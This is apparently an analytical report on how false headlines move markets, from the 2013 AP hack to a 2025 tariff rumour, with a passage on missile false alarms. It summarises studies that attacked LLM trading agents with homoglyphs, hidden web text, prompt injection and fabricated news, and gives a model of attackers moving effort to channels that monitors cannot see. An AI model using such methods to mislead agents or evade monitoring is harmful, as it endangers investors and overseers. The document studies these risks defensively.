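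Rogow presented the keyword program as an established fact, but according to the same article, regulators had not identified the firm or firms behind the selling. Without a named firm or its trading records, the program's existence is an inference. It is also unclear how many programs could have processed the tweet. Fortune reported that a Harvard professor had estimated the year before that nearly a third of high-frequency firms were evaluating whether to use material such as news articles, but a firm evaluating a data source may never trade on it.

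The timing is also in dispute. The International Business Times wrote that the Dow plunged "within seconds". A blog post, *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, used the blogger's own price charts to argue that selling began about two minutes after the tweet. E-mini futures then lost about 16 points in two or three minutes, and were back at their earlier level six minutes after the tweet. A two-minute delay is long enough for a person to read the message, tell a colleague and sell, but it would also fit programs that wait until many accounts have repeated a story, or that followed the first human sales.

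It seems most likely that some people and perhaps a few programs acted on the words, while more programs acted on the price. Working out the proportions would require records of who traded when, like those Kirilenko and colleagues used for the 2010 crash.

Some automated traders stayed out of the market. Rogow describes programs that compared the tweet with dozens of other variables, including reports from other verified sources and the locations that tweets came from, and switched themselves off when nothing confirmed it. Such a check relies on independent evidence, which does not fail for the same reasons as the tweet. Rogow also lists the movement of the wider market, but this was independent only until the tweet caused some selling. After that, falling prices would have seemed to confirm that something terrible had happened.

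### The Pentagon image and the tariff headline

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a fake photograph of smoke near the Pentagon, apparently generated by AI, spread on social media. Saliba (2023), in *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion*, reported that a verified Twitter account posing as a news organisation posted it at about 8:42. The US stock market opened at 9:30, but the fall reported in the press came only after 10:00. The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter* reported that an account called Deltaone shared the picture at 10:06 and that the market was down 0.26 per cent by 10:10, though other reports put the fall at about 0.3 per cent. The delay suggests that the picture affected prices only when it reached accounts that traders followed.

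A movement of 0.3 per cent is small enough to happen by chance. The best evidence that the picture caused it comes from an AP report in the Dumas Clarion, which said that gold and US government bonds briefly rose, as they often do when investors are frightened. Share prices recovered as news spread that the picture was fake, though TRT World reported that the disturbance lasted ten minutes or more. Someone made the picture and someone wrote a false caption, so the deception was deliberate, but it is not known whether its author was thinking of the stock market. The news agency AFP, in a report carried by The New Arab, traced the earliest tweet it could find to an account that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory, but could not find out where the image came from.

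The largest of the three movements may have begun with an honest mistake. On Monday 7 April 2025, US shares were falling because investors feared President Trump's new tariffs. That morning, a Fox News interviewer had asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. About two hours later, according to Euronews (2025), an X account called Hammer Capital, which had about 800 followers, published the first known post of the false report. It claimed Hassett had said that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found that Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous account with 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, repeated the claim two minutes later.

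The S&P 500 rose by nearly 6 per cent in about ten minutes, adding $2.4 trillion to the value of its companies, according to the Irish news site The Journal. Fortune (2025) put the rise at over 7 per cent. The White House then called the report "fake news", and the index lost nearly all of its gain. The confusion lasted less than half an hour, according to the Associated Press's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025). After more large swings on other news, the index closed down 0.2 per cent.

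Established news organisations helped to spread the claim. Presenters on the business channel CNBC read the headline out at about 10:14 while trying to explain the sudden rally, and Reuters then sent its customers an alert citing CNBC. A trader or program that required two reputable sources would now have had both, even though neither outlet had any evidence beyond the original posts. There was also a feedback loop, since rising prices had led CNBC to broadcast a claim that gave people another reason to buy.

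The Associated Press said the report's origin was unclear but that it apparently came from a misinterpretation of Hassett's interview. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) also attributed it to one person's error. The claim was plausible, and two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, though not China. Programs probably did some of the buying, since many investors use software that searches news for signals to buy or sell, according to a report circulated by Axios. But people were also involved at several points, from the news presenters to the traders who cheered on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange.

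| | AP tweet, 2013 | Pentagon image, 2023 | Tariff headline, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in S&P 500 | down 0.9% | down about 0.3% | up nearly 6% (over 7% in one report) |
| Duration | a few minutes | about ten minutes | under half an hour |
| What ended it | denials by the AP and the White House | denial by the local fire department and news reports | denial by the White House |
| Deliberate deception? | yes | yes, by an unknown author | apparently not |

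The 2013 hackers had by far the most trusted source, yet the unsupported headline of 2025 moved the index about six times as far. The tariffs affected the profits of companies throughout the index, and traders were already so anxious that any good news would have attracted many buyers. In such a market the gain is probably higher than usual. Three cases that differ in many other ways are too few to separate these effects.

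Trading programs still act on social media posts. Graham, Chorazy and Harrington (2026) write in *The market moves before Trump posts* that automated systems take in the president's posts within seconds and decide on trades a few seconds later. If someone hijacked his account, the first trades would follow even sooner than they did after the AP hack, leaving less time to issue a denial before them.

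### Experiments on a single trader

The real cases cannot show how a particular program would have behaved without the false report, so researchers attack programs of their own. The first experiments altered numbers. In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020), Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues changed a stream of real market data to mislead three trading algorithms. They used adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors in a machine-learning system. Miot tested the idea on a simulated order book in *Adversarial trading* (2021) and found that it could harm some participants. Later work turned to text. For example, IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes an attack on stock-prediction models through altered tweets.

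To find out how much money such an attack would cost, Rizvani and colleagues ran their trading system on 14 months of real data and altered headlines on just one day. In some runs they replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so the system failed to connect the headline with the company. In others they added text that a web page hides from human readers but the model still processes. The first method misled FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, 99 per cent of the time, and the second 67 per cent.

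On average the system's total return over the 14 months fell by about 3 per cent. In the worst case the annual return was 17.7 percentage points lower. The system still made a profit, so its owner might never have noticed. The experiment measured only one trader's losses, and it used historical prices, which the system's trades could not affect.

In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) reworded financial text so that it still read naturally, and the changes misled language models in 93.4 per cent of attempts. That figure measures how often a model misjudges a text. Whether a trader loses money also depends on how the rest of the system uses that judgement and how the share price then moves.

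*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) considers an attacker who can only post ordinary, visible text in public. The researchers built a trading agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and had it trade 15 US stocks. They recorded its decision when given genuine news, then added one false item and counted the attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. Without a false item, the decision did not change in any of 150 repeated runs.

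False news changed the trading agent's decision in 62 per cent of runs. Prompt injection, which hides instructions for a language model in material it is asked to process, worked in only 14 per cent. The agent was instructed to trade on news, so a false report could work without making it disobey its instructions. Two short reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and the other of a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, changed the decision every time for all 15 shares.

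The agent responded to the report's style at least as much as to its claim. When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent wording from the report of the arrest, the attack's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero. They tested only one stock, with five runs per version, but the result suggests that the agent treated the mention of a source as proof, though it could not check with the source.

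Larger models were less susceptible, but they still changed their decisions often. On five of the strongest attacks, GPT-4o changed its decision 44 per cent of the time and the reasoning model GPT-5 45 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. False reports that Wang and Saxena mixed into the feed as ordinary headlines changed between 46 and 72 per cent of the decisions of four models from three companies. Adding up to 240 genuine-sounding headlines about the economy did not reduce the effect of a false report. But none of those headlines contradicted the report, and in all three real cases a denial ended the market movement.

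Adding more agents can fail to stop false news for the same reason that CNBC and Reuters failed to stop it in 2025. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) examines how misleading signals spread between agents that make decisions together inside a trading system, rather than across a market. In Wang and Saxena's team, three analyst agents debated the news before a fourth agent traded, and false reports still succeeded 74 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a lone agent. The analysts had repeated the story to one another until it looked like a consensus. When they reported separately to another agent that compared their assessments, the rate fell to 9 per cent.

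The financial effects were surprisingly mild, since the attacker could choose the trade but couldn't control how the market moved afterwards. The agent had $10,000 of its owner's money and another $10,000 of borrowed money, and it typically committed about $16,000 to the trade the attacker wanted. After a single false report, accounts were worth slightly more on average than they would have been otherwise, by $30 after false good news and $125 after false bad news. Over two months of repeated attacks, false good news left the owners $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock happened to rise, and false bad news cost them $309.

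The agent's trades in *Fake News, Real Crashes* had no effect on prices, so the paper does not measure a crash. Wang and Saxena argue that thousands of agents reading the same post could move a market together. It would take about 256,000 agents, each selling $16,000 worth, to match the $4.1 billion that Waddell & Reed set out to sell in 2010. Moving the price of a thinly traded share would take far fewer.

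### From one account to a simulated market

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a second paper by the same researchers, does let the agents move prices. The researchers first asked three language models to manage a holding of 300 shares. After an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77 per cent of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

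The models also received the false reports that had moved real markets. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90 per cent of cases after the AP tweet and the Pentagon report, while Luna almost always held its shares and replied that the news needed confirmation. But Luna sold every time it received a version of a fake press release that, in 2000, cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

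Wang and Saxena had replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President" in the AP tweet. With the original name, Gemini sold only 28 per cent of the time, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini had apparently learned about that hoax from its training data, which would not help it recognise a new one.

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in one stock worth $100 a share. Ordinary investors bought when the price fell below $100 and sold when it rose above that. Up to 800 agents, each holding 300 shares, followed the decisions measured earlier and acted every four minutes. By itself, the false report about the SEC lowered the price by 0.1 per cent. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by at least 5 per cent in 2 per cent of runs. It fell that far in 92 per cent of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 300 or more.

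In the same simulation, a seller who spread 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6 per cent. When 400 agents, which together held the same number of shares, responded to the headline within about four minutes, the price fell by 9 to 10 per cent because buyers could not keep up.

This crash doesn't require a chain of reactions. Luna did not sell merely because prices fell, so its agents hardly triggered one another's sales, yet they crashed the market almost as often as the others. In the gain model, a trigger that sets off n reactions at once leads to an average total of n/(1 − g) reactions. Even when the gain g is zero, the total is n, which can be very large for a headline because every program receives it at the same time. DeepSeek did sell when prices fell, which added feedback. Without any false news, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened a crash like that of 2010 from 9.2 to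 17.3 per cent.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that the agents act within the same few minutes. When each agent acted on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 per cent of runs, but 600 crashed it in 97 per cent. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

The false SEC report never triggered the trading pause that US exchanges use for large shares in 300 simulated runs, because the pause compares the current price with the average over the previous five minutes, and that average was falling too. Requiring a second source before an agent could act removed the agents' effect entirely, but only because the simulation assumed that no second source would repeat the report. When half of 400 agents received false confirmation, the market crashed in 88 per cent of runs. The tariff headline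 received false confirmation within minutes.

The simulation shows that a false headline could crash the market in a single share under these conditions, but not that the conditions exist. The simulated share was thinly traded, and every agent owned it. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1 per cent of the more than 150,000 AI-traded accounts that the retail broker Robinhood had reported by September 2026, but those 1,500 accounts would all have to hold the same share and respond to the false headline in the same way.

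## Attacks on financial AI agents that share one model

In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a false headline reliably caused a crash only when hundreds of agents sold the same share within a few minutes. Agents are more likely to act alike if they run on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that many companies adapt. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, August 2026) sets out a mathematical theory of this risk and of how an attacker would exploit it. Sriram Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. They chose its numbers as illustrations and did not estimate them from any real market, so the theory can show what follows from its assumptions but not how likely an attack is.

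### From one agent to many

A bank calculates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the money it would then lose, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this formula to AI agents by multiplying the probability that an agent does something harmful, the severity of the harm, and the agent's reach, meaning how much its action can affect. Suppose an agent that pays suppliers has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of using the wrong account numbers, each wrong payment costs $10,000, and 50 payments go out before anyone stops it. The expected harm is 0.001 × $10,000 × 50, or $500 a day. Limiting the agent to five payments at a time would reduce this to $50.

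Banks also hold capital to absorb loan losses that are larger than expected. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no reserve can absorb irreversible harm, such as a leak of customers' data. They count irrevocable payments as irreversible harm too, which is less convincing because a bank can use its capital to compensate a customer who loses money.

A flaw in a shared model affects all the agents at once. If every firm's agent ran on a different model, the errors would be largely independent, and the average harm per agent in a big group would hardly vary. In one of the monograph's examples, ordinary errors cause each agent an average of 0.15 units of harm, and a shared fault, which occurs in 3 per cent of periods, adds one more unit for every agent. Three of the worst five periods out of 100 include the shared fault, so the average harm per agent in those five is 3/5 + 0.15, or 0.75. This average is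 the same for ten agents as for ten thousand. Nagaraj and Lee call the model a common exposure because adding firms averages out the ordinary errors but doesn't reduce the harm per agent from the shared fault.

A fault can also start in one agent and spread to others that use its output. The gain is the number of agents that receive each agent's output, times the chance that the fault passes to each of them. With six recipients and a one in ten chance, the gain is 0.6 and the fault soon dies out. If the gain is above 1, the fault can reach a substantial fraction, S, of all the agents. An agent stays unaffected only if no affected agent passes the fault to it, and in a large random network the chance of that is e^(−gS), where g is the gain. So S = 1 − e^(−gS), which gives about 18 per cent of agents at a gain of 1.1 and about 80 per cent at a gain of 2.

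### When somebody chooses the fault

Nagaraj and Lee separate accidents from attacks by what determines when and where the fault occurs. An accident, such as a faulty update sent to every agent, happens at a random time and affects the shared model by chance, and the formulas above apply to it unchanged. An attacker studies the system before choosing the time, place and size of the shock. Someone who could make trading agents sell together could wait for an afternoon when buyers were already scarce, as they were on 6 May 2010.

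Choosing where to start a fault helps an attacker because many chains die out early. At a gain of 2, a fault that starts in a random agent has about an 80 per cent chance of spreading widely. If it does, it reaches about 80 per cent of agents, so the average reach is about 64 per cent. Nagaraj and Lee assume that an attacker can always start in the right place and reach the full 80 per cent. This assumption is generous, because the attacker would have to know in advance which links will carry the fault. The attacker can also try to raise the gain. In the example with six recipients, raising the chance of transmission from one in ten to one in six brings the gain up to 1.

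Separating the agents into groups that cannot affect one another limits the damage from a single point of entry. With four equal groups and a gain of 2 within each, the fault reaches at most about 20 per cent of all agents. An attacker who gets into all four groups can still spread the fault to 80 per cent of agents, so the separation achieves little if one stolen password gives access to all of them.

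### The attacker's incentive

Attackers have more to gain from attacking a model that more firms use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on a shared model costs $5 million, has a 0.1 probability of success, and if successful yields $2 million from each firm using the model. If 10 firms use it, the expected yield is 0.1 × 10 × $2 million = $2 million, which is less than the attack costs. With 100 firms, the expected yield is $20 million. The attacker breaks even at 25 firms.

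The monograph's version also includes the expected punishment and what the attacker could earn by attacking a single firm instead. With its illustrative numbers, a thief who fears punishment prefers to attack the shared model once 36 agents use it, while a saboteur who values the damage itself prefers to do so once five agents use it. A larger prize also gives the attacker reason to try harder. When Nagaraj and Lee let the attacker choose how much effort to make, the average harm per agent in the worst 5 per cent of periods rose from 0.16 with one agent to 1.15 with 100 or more. When the cause was an accident, that average stayed at 0.75 regardless of the number of agents.

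This result assumes that the prize grows in proportion to the number of firms and that the cost of the attack does not grow with it. Either assumption could be wrong. A thief may be unable to move the proceeds from 100 firms before banks freeze the accounts. A provider with more customers can also spend more on security. In the illustration, each additional firm adds $200,000 to the expected yield. If the provider's spending added $250,000 per firm to the cost of an attack, the attack would be unprofitable regardless of the number of firms.

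Nagaraj and Lee also argue that past cybercrime is a poor guide to the worst case, because thieves who choose easier targets commit most of it. In their example, saboteurs cause a catastrophe in 4 per cent of cases. The worst 4 per cent of cases are then all sabotage, so data on theft can't help estimate the damage. That is a good reason to test banks against imagined attacks as well as past ones. But the 4 per cent is an assumption, and if the true figure were one in a million, sabotage would hardly affect the average of the worst 4 per cent.

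### Whether detection moves attackers toward irreversible harm

Nagaraj and Lee claim that better detection can increase irreversible harm. In their model, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a channel that the defender can monitor and an unmonitorable one that leads to irreversible harm. As monitoring improves, the monitored channel becomes less rewarding, so the attacker shifts effort to the other. With their illustrative numbers, heavy spending on detection raises the unmonitorable channel's share of the effort from 14 per cent to over 99 per cent, and the harm done through it from 0.15 to 0.40.

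The same formulas also show a benefit that the monograph plays down. Harm through the monitored channel falls from about 0.93 to almost nothing, so total harm drops from about 1.08 to 0.40. In this example, the spending makes matters worse only if a unit of irreversible harm is at least 3.7 times as bad as a unit of reversible harm. That may be true of a corrupted payments ledger, but each case needs its own argument.

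The assumption that attackers have a fixed amount of effort matters more. It might fit a small group of skilled hackers who will attack something regardless. But if attackers can buy more effort at a constant price, they add effort to the unmonitored channel until another unit would bring in no more than it costs. Monitoring the other channel does not change that point, so it no longer shifts effort to the unmonitored one. Better detection may even reduce irreversible harm if an attacker must pay for tools or research before using either channel, because the attack as a whole may no longer be worth the expense.

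Nagaraj and Lee also calculate that a defender facing a sufficiently capable attacker should spend nothing on detection. This conclusion assumes the shift just described and is sensitive to the defender's budget. By their formula, if the budget in the example doubles, the attacker capability required for this conclusion rises from about 2.5 to 18.

Their alternative is prevention: removing an agent's ability to do the harmful thing, for example by capping its orders or withholding its authority to make large payments. Prevention limits the harm and also reduces what attackers can gain, so they try less hard. In their model, removing half of the dangerous ability therefore cuts the rate of catastrophes to a quarter. This argument for limiting what an agent can do is stronger than the claim about detection and does not depend on it.

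### Why firms may spend too little on prevention

Suppose a safeguard costs a firm $3 million and reduces expected losses by $2 million at that firm and by $4 million at firms connected to it. The safeguard is worth $6 million in all, but the firm loses $1 million by buying it. Nagaraj and Lee show that the firms whose failures would reach the most others fall furthest short of their ideal level of prevention. In a simulated network of 200 firms, requiring each firm to meet that level cut expected harm by 39 per cent.

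In earlier theories, firms might protect themselves if they could trust the others to do the same, so a meeting or an industry agreement could help. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so encouragement changes nothing. They conclude that regulators must either impose a minimum level of protection or cut the links between firms.

This argument holds only if harm spreads from firm to firm and a firm doesn't have to pay for the harm it passes on. The first condition is plausible for payments and for markets where many agents trade the same assets. The second holds less well in practice, since customers can sue, and insurers and trading partners can demand safeguards before they do business. A model provider also has reason to protect all its customers at once, although it may lose much less from an attack than they do. The 39 per cent figure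 depends on the invented network and on a regulator who knows each firm's ideal level of prevention. The monograph is also inconsistent about contagion, because its list of assumptions describes contagion that travels one step, while the theorem includes every path.

### How concentrated and autonomous financial AI is

The theory applies to agents that run on one model and can take harmful actions on their own. The most detailed official figures on both points are in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Foundation models made up 17 per cent of uses of AI. Outside suppliers provided a third of all uses, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The three largest model providers accounted for 44 per cent of the model providers that firms named, and the three largest cloud providers accounted for 73 per cent of the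 cloud providers named.

On those figures, the three leading model providers averaged less than 15 per cent each, although one may have had far more than the others. If the shares applied to 100 firms, which the survey does not establish, the average leading model provider would serve about 15 of them, too few for the attack in the illustration to be profitable. The leading cloud providers would average about 24, almost exactly the break-even point. An attacker who wants to reach many firms might therefore target the cloud rather than the model, and Nagaraj and Lee's argument covers both.

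These numbers are old for such a fast-moving technology, but the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still relies on findings from 2024 while regulators carry out a new survey. Other countries have the same difficulty. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, examined how much firms rely on a few critical AI suppliers and how easily firms could replace those suppliers. According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the Board found that regulators were at an "early stage" in tracking AI risks, and that limited data made it particularly hard to monitor dependence on suppliers and correlated behaviour in markets.

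Autonomy is even harder to measure. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* reports that 55 per cent of uses in the 2024 survey involved some automated decision-making, and 24 per cent of those were semi-autonomous. On 1 April 2026, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. She added that the risks were likely to increase, perhaps rapidly. The Bank was also working with other countries to simulate when AI trading agents might herd.

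A seemingly opposite assessment came later that month in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), produced with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and other institutions. It lists dependence on critical suppliers among the emerging systemic risks. Cambridge Network's *Cambridge report finds AI integration gap and risks in financial services* quotes the Centre's director, Bryan Zhang, as saying that agentic systems "have crossed into the mainstream". Both assessments can be right, because many firms may use agents for customer service or programming while few let them move large sums. The Cambridge survey also found a wide gap between experiments and use throughout a firm. The theory requires agents that move large sums, and so far there is little sign of them on a large scale.

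Official evidence gives more support to the general argument about shared suppliers. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) includes a scenario in which large firms defend themselves well but an attack or a precautionary shutdown at a common supplier disrupts several of them at once. The Bank notes that the IMF's analysis of AI-enabled cyber risk has emphasised the same danger. The Bank also expects more accidental errors and outages, because AI now finds software flaws so quickly that firms must rush to install far more fixes. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' concern that outside suppliers change their products at short notice, leaving firms little control.

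The July report adds that firms may come to rely on a handful of AI companies for their cyber defences. Nagaraj and Lee make a related point about using many AI monitors to watch for attacks. If the monitors share a model, they tend to miss the same attacks, so each extra monitor helps less than the last. For example, when the correlation between their errors is 0.3, even thousands of monitors cannot reduce the variance of the combined error below 30 per cent of a single monitor's.

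### The case for diverse models and human approval

Spreading firms across several models reduces the incentive to attack. If the 100 firms in the illustration divide equally among five models, an attack on one model would yield an expected $4 million, which no longer covers its $5 million cost. Nagaraj and Lee accept model diversity as one way to reduce a common exposure.

How much using different models helps depends on how easily an attack on one transfers to the others. If the first attack costs $5 million and adapting it costs $1 million for each of the other four models, an attacker can target all five for $9 million and expect $20 million in return. Some attacks seem to transfer well, since the false reports in Wang and Saxena's tests misled models from several companies. Attacks that exploit a technical quirk of one model may transfer less well, but nobody has measured this well for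 financial agents. Smaller providers may also be easier to break into. Agents on different models can still fail together if they copy one another in a crisis, or if one compromised agent misleads the rest with a plausible message.

Human approval reduces the harm from a successful attack. If staff at each firm stopped four out of five of the attacker's transactions, the yield per firm would fall to $400,000 and the break-even point would rise from 25 firms to 125. Approval also calls into question Nagaraj and Lee's broadest result, that only prevention works against irreversible harm. They derive it from an axiom that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. That is reasonable if the check comes after the action or takes longer than the action, but a reviewer has time to stop a payment that cannot leave without approval. Nagaraj and Lee themselves recommend separate confirmation of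 large irrevocable payment batches, and classify it as prevention.

Breeden said in a speech in Portugal that keeping a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. A trading agent that waits for approval of every order loses most of its purpose, and an employee who sees hundreds of requests a day may approve them by habit. A deception that fools the agent may also fool the employee, especially if the agent writes the summary that the employee reads. Approval is most useful for rare, large and irrevocable actions, where a delay does little harm and the reviewer can check the facts with someone other than the agent.

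Regulators can also reduce the common exposure by supervising the model provider. Nagaraj and Lee want them to treat providers of foundation models as critical suppliers, and to charge firms more the more they concentrate their reliance on one provider. Britain already has a legal regime for critical suppliers to finance, but by April 2026 the government had not designated any company under it. The Treasury Committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring the major AI and cloud companies under the regime by the end of the year, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

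## False alarms in missile early warning, and whether an enemy could cause one

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so all the checks on a nuclear launch have to come beforehand. One of those checks is a person who decides whether a warning is real. False warnings date back to at least 1960, when a US radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and reported a missile attack. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, includes that episode. Four later alarms are better known: two in the United States, in November 1979 and June 1980, one in the Soviet Union in September 1983, and one in Russia in January 1995. All four were accidents, but an adversary trying to cause a false warning would have to get past the same checks, so it matters how far each alarm went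 and what stopped it.

### How a signal becomes a warning

Infrared sensors on satellites can detect the intense heat of a rising missile soon after launch. Radars on the ground pick the missile up once it has climbed above the horizon, and track its course. In the United States, computers combine these reports and pass them to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly. Its officers judge whether the launch is real and whether it threatens North America, and alert national leaders through a conference call.

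*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes US Strategic Command's 2011 instruction on missile warning, parts of which may now be out of date. Operators must first distinguish a launch from background noise such as the aurora or glare from the Sun, then work out whether it threatens the United States or its allies, and notify the command centres. According to the instruction, no setting of the system will eliminate false reports. The main protection against them is "dual phenomenology", which means looking for the attack with both infrared sensors and radar. Because the two rely on different physics, each can independently confirm what the other detects. Glare that confuses an infrared sensor, for example, does not produce a radar echo.

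The rules are looser for shorter-range missiles aimed at US forces abroad. These missiles may land within minutes, so commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. In peacetime, an operator in this regional system must take two separate actions to release a warning message. A site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis, when a mistaken message could do the most harm.

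Even a long-range attack leaves little time, because an intercontinental missile can reach its target within half an hour. At the end of the 1960s, the United States was preparing to deploy satellites that would give 25 to 30 minutes' warning. Its older radars gave about 15 minutes, and its system for detecting missiles from submarines near the coast gave only three to seven. Checking the warning and reaching the president take up part of that time. Dumbacher (2025), in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, points out that US law allows a president to order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone. The president can also wait until an enemy weapon has exploded. Waiting is less risky for a country that would still have enough weapons to retaliate after an attack, as the United States would.

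Soviet leaders expected to wait for confirmation of an attack before ordering a launch, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. In peacetime, the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. After an alarm, political and military leaders would hold a conference call, and could then send a preliminary command that made it possible to transmit a launch order. Confirmation would normally be nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, so a false alarm could not complete the sequence. Dumbacher, by contrast, describes both US and Russian forces as ready to launch on warning, before anything has exploded. Russia's published doctrine has mentioned this option since 2020, though Podvig suggests that the purpose of mentioning it may be to keep an attacker uncertain.

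### The US alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a Soviet missile attack. The same information appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD launched ten fighter aircraft, and the president's airborne command post for directing a nuclear war took off without him.

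NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

The alarm ended because other warning systems were reporting no launches. Resolving it took less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, which relies on a US diplomatic account from the time. Three command centres had shown the same attack, but their agreement did not confirm it because all three displays drew on the same false data.

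The diplomatic account also states that no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) states instead that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Diplomats had good reason to play the incident down, but the National Security Archive's account of the day mentions only the fighters and the command post, which fits the diplomats' version better.

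Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in a 1996 memoir that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, had told him about being woken at 3 a.m. that night by a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles. By this account, a second call reported 2,200, and Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. But sources told the New York Times in 1979 that nobody had informed top officials, so at least one of these accounts must be wrong.

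A computer chip worth 46 cents probably caused two false alarms in June 1980. NORAD's computers regularly sent messages giving the number of missiles launched, normally "000". On 3 June some of the zeros changed to twos, so the messages reported 2 submarine-launched missiles and then 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific, and the president's taxied into position near Washington but stayed on the ground. Commanders went no further because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. NORAD kept the computers running to find the fault, which caused another false alarm three days later, and the bomber force responded again. Even after the second alarm, engineers could not make the suspect chip fail in tests.

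In both years the fault lay between the sensors and the operators' screens, so checking the sensors exposed it. Sensors also caused false alarms. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon misidentified an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a threat assessment conference, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

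In 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect the US alert, raise their own, and so start a chain reaction. A US defence official would not rule it out, and said he hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. When two sides watch each other, every precaution one takes feeds into the other's warning system, and how far the alerts escalate depends on how each side interprets what it sees. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already written to Carter about the 1979 alarm, calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger". It is unclear whether his intelligence services had detected the alert or he had learned about it from American newspapers.

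### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

The Soviet alarm came at a worse time. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that in 1983 senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike. On the night of 26 September that year, a computer processing data from the country's new warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the satellite command centre that night. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the satellites' visual picture showed no launches. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. An investigation later found that the software had misinterpreted the signal in difficult lighting.

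Petrov had several reasons to doubt the computer. He thought that a surprise attack was unlikely and that a real one would involve far more missiles. He also knew that the satellite system, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier, gave false alarms.

Podvig thinks the danger was smaller than suggested by the many accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The computer had already sent its alarm up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff, where such alarms arrived fairly regularly. There is no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on it, and the most they could have done at that stage was send the preliminary command. Podvig accepts that Petrov's report helped, but believes others would probably have recognised the alarm as false without it.

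Two older Soviet incidents support him. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the live computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked, without telling his superiors. The computer reported a missile attack from China to every command centre up to the General Staff. A headquarters called off the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed, and nobody activated the procedure for a retaliatory launch. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty missile command centres at once. Only one obeyed, because the officers at the others realised the order was a mistake.

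### The Norwegian rocket

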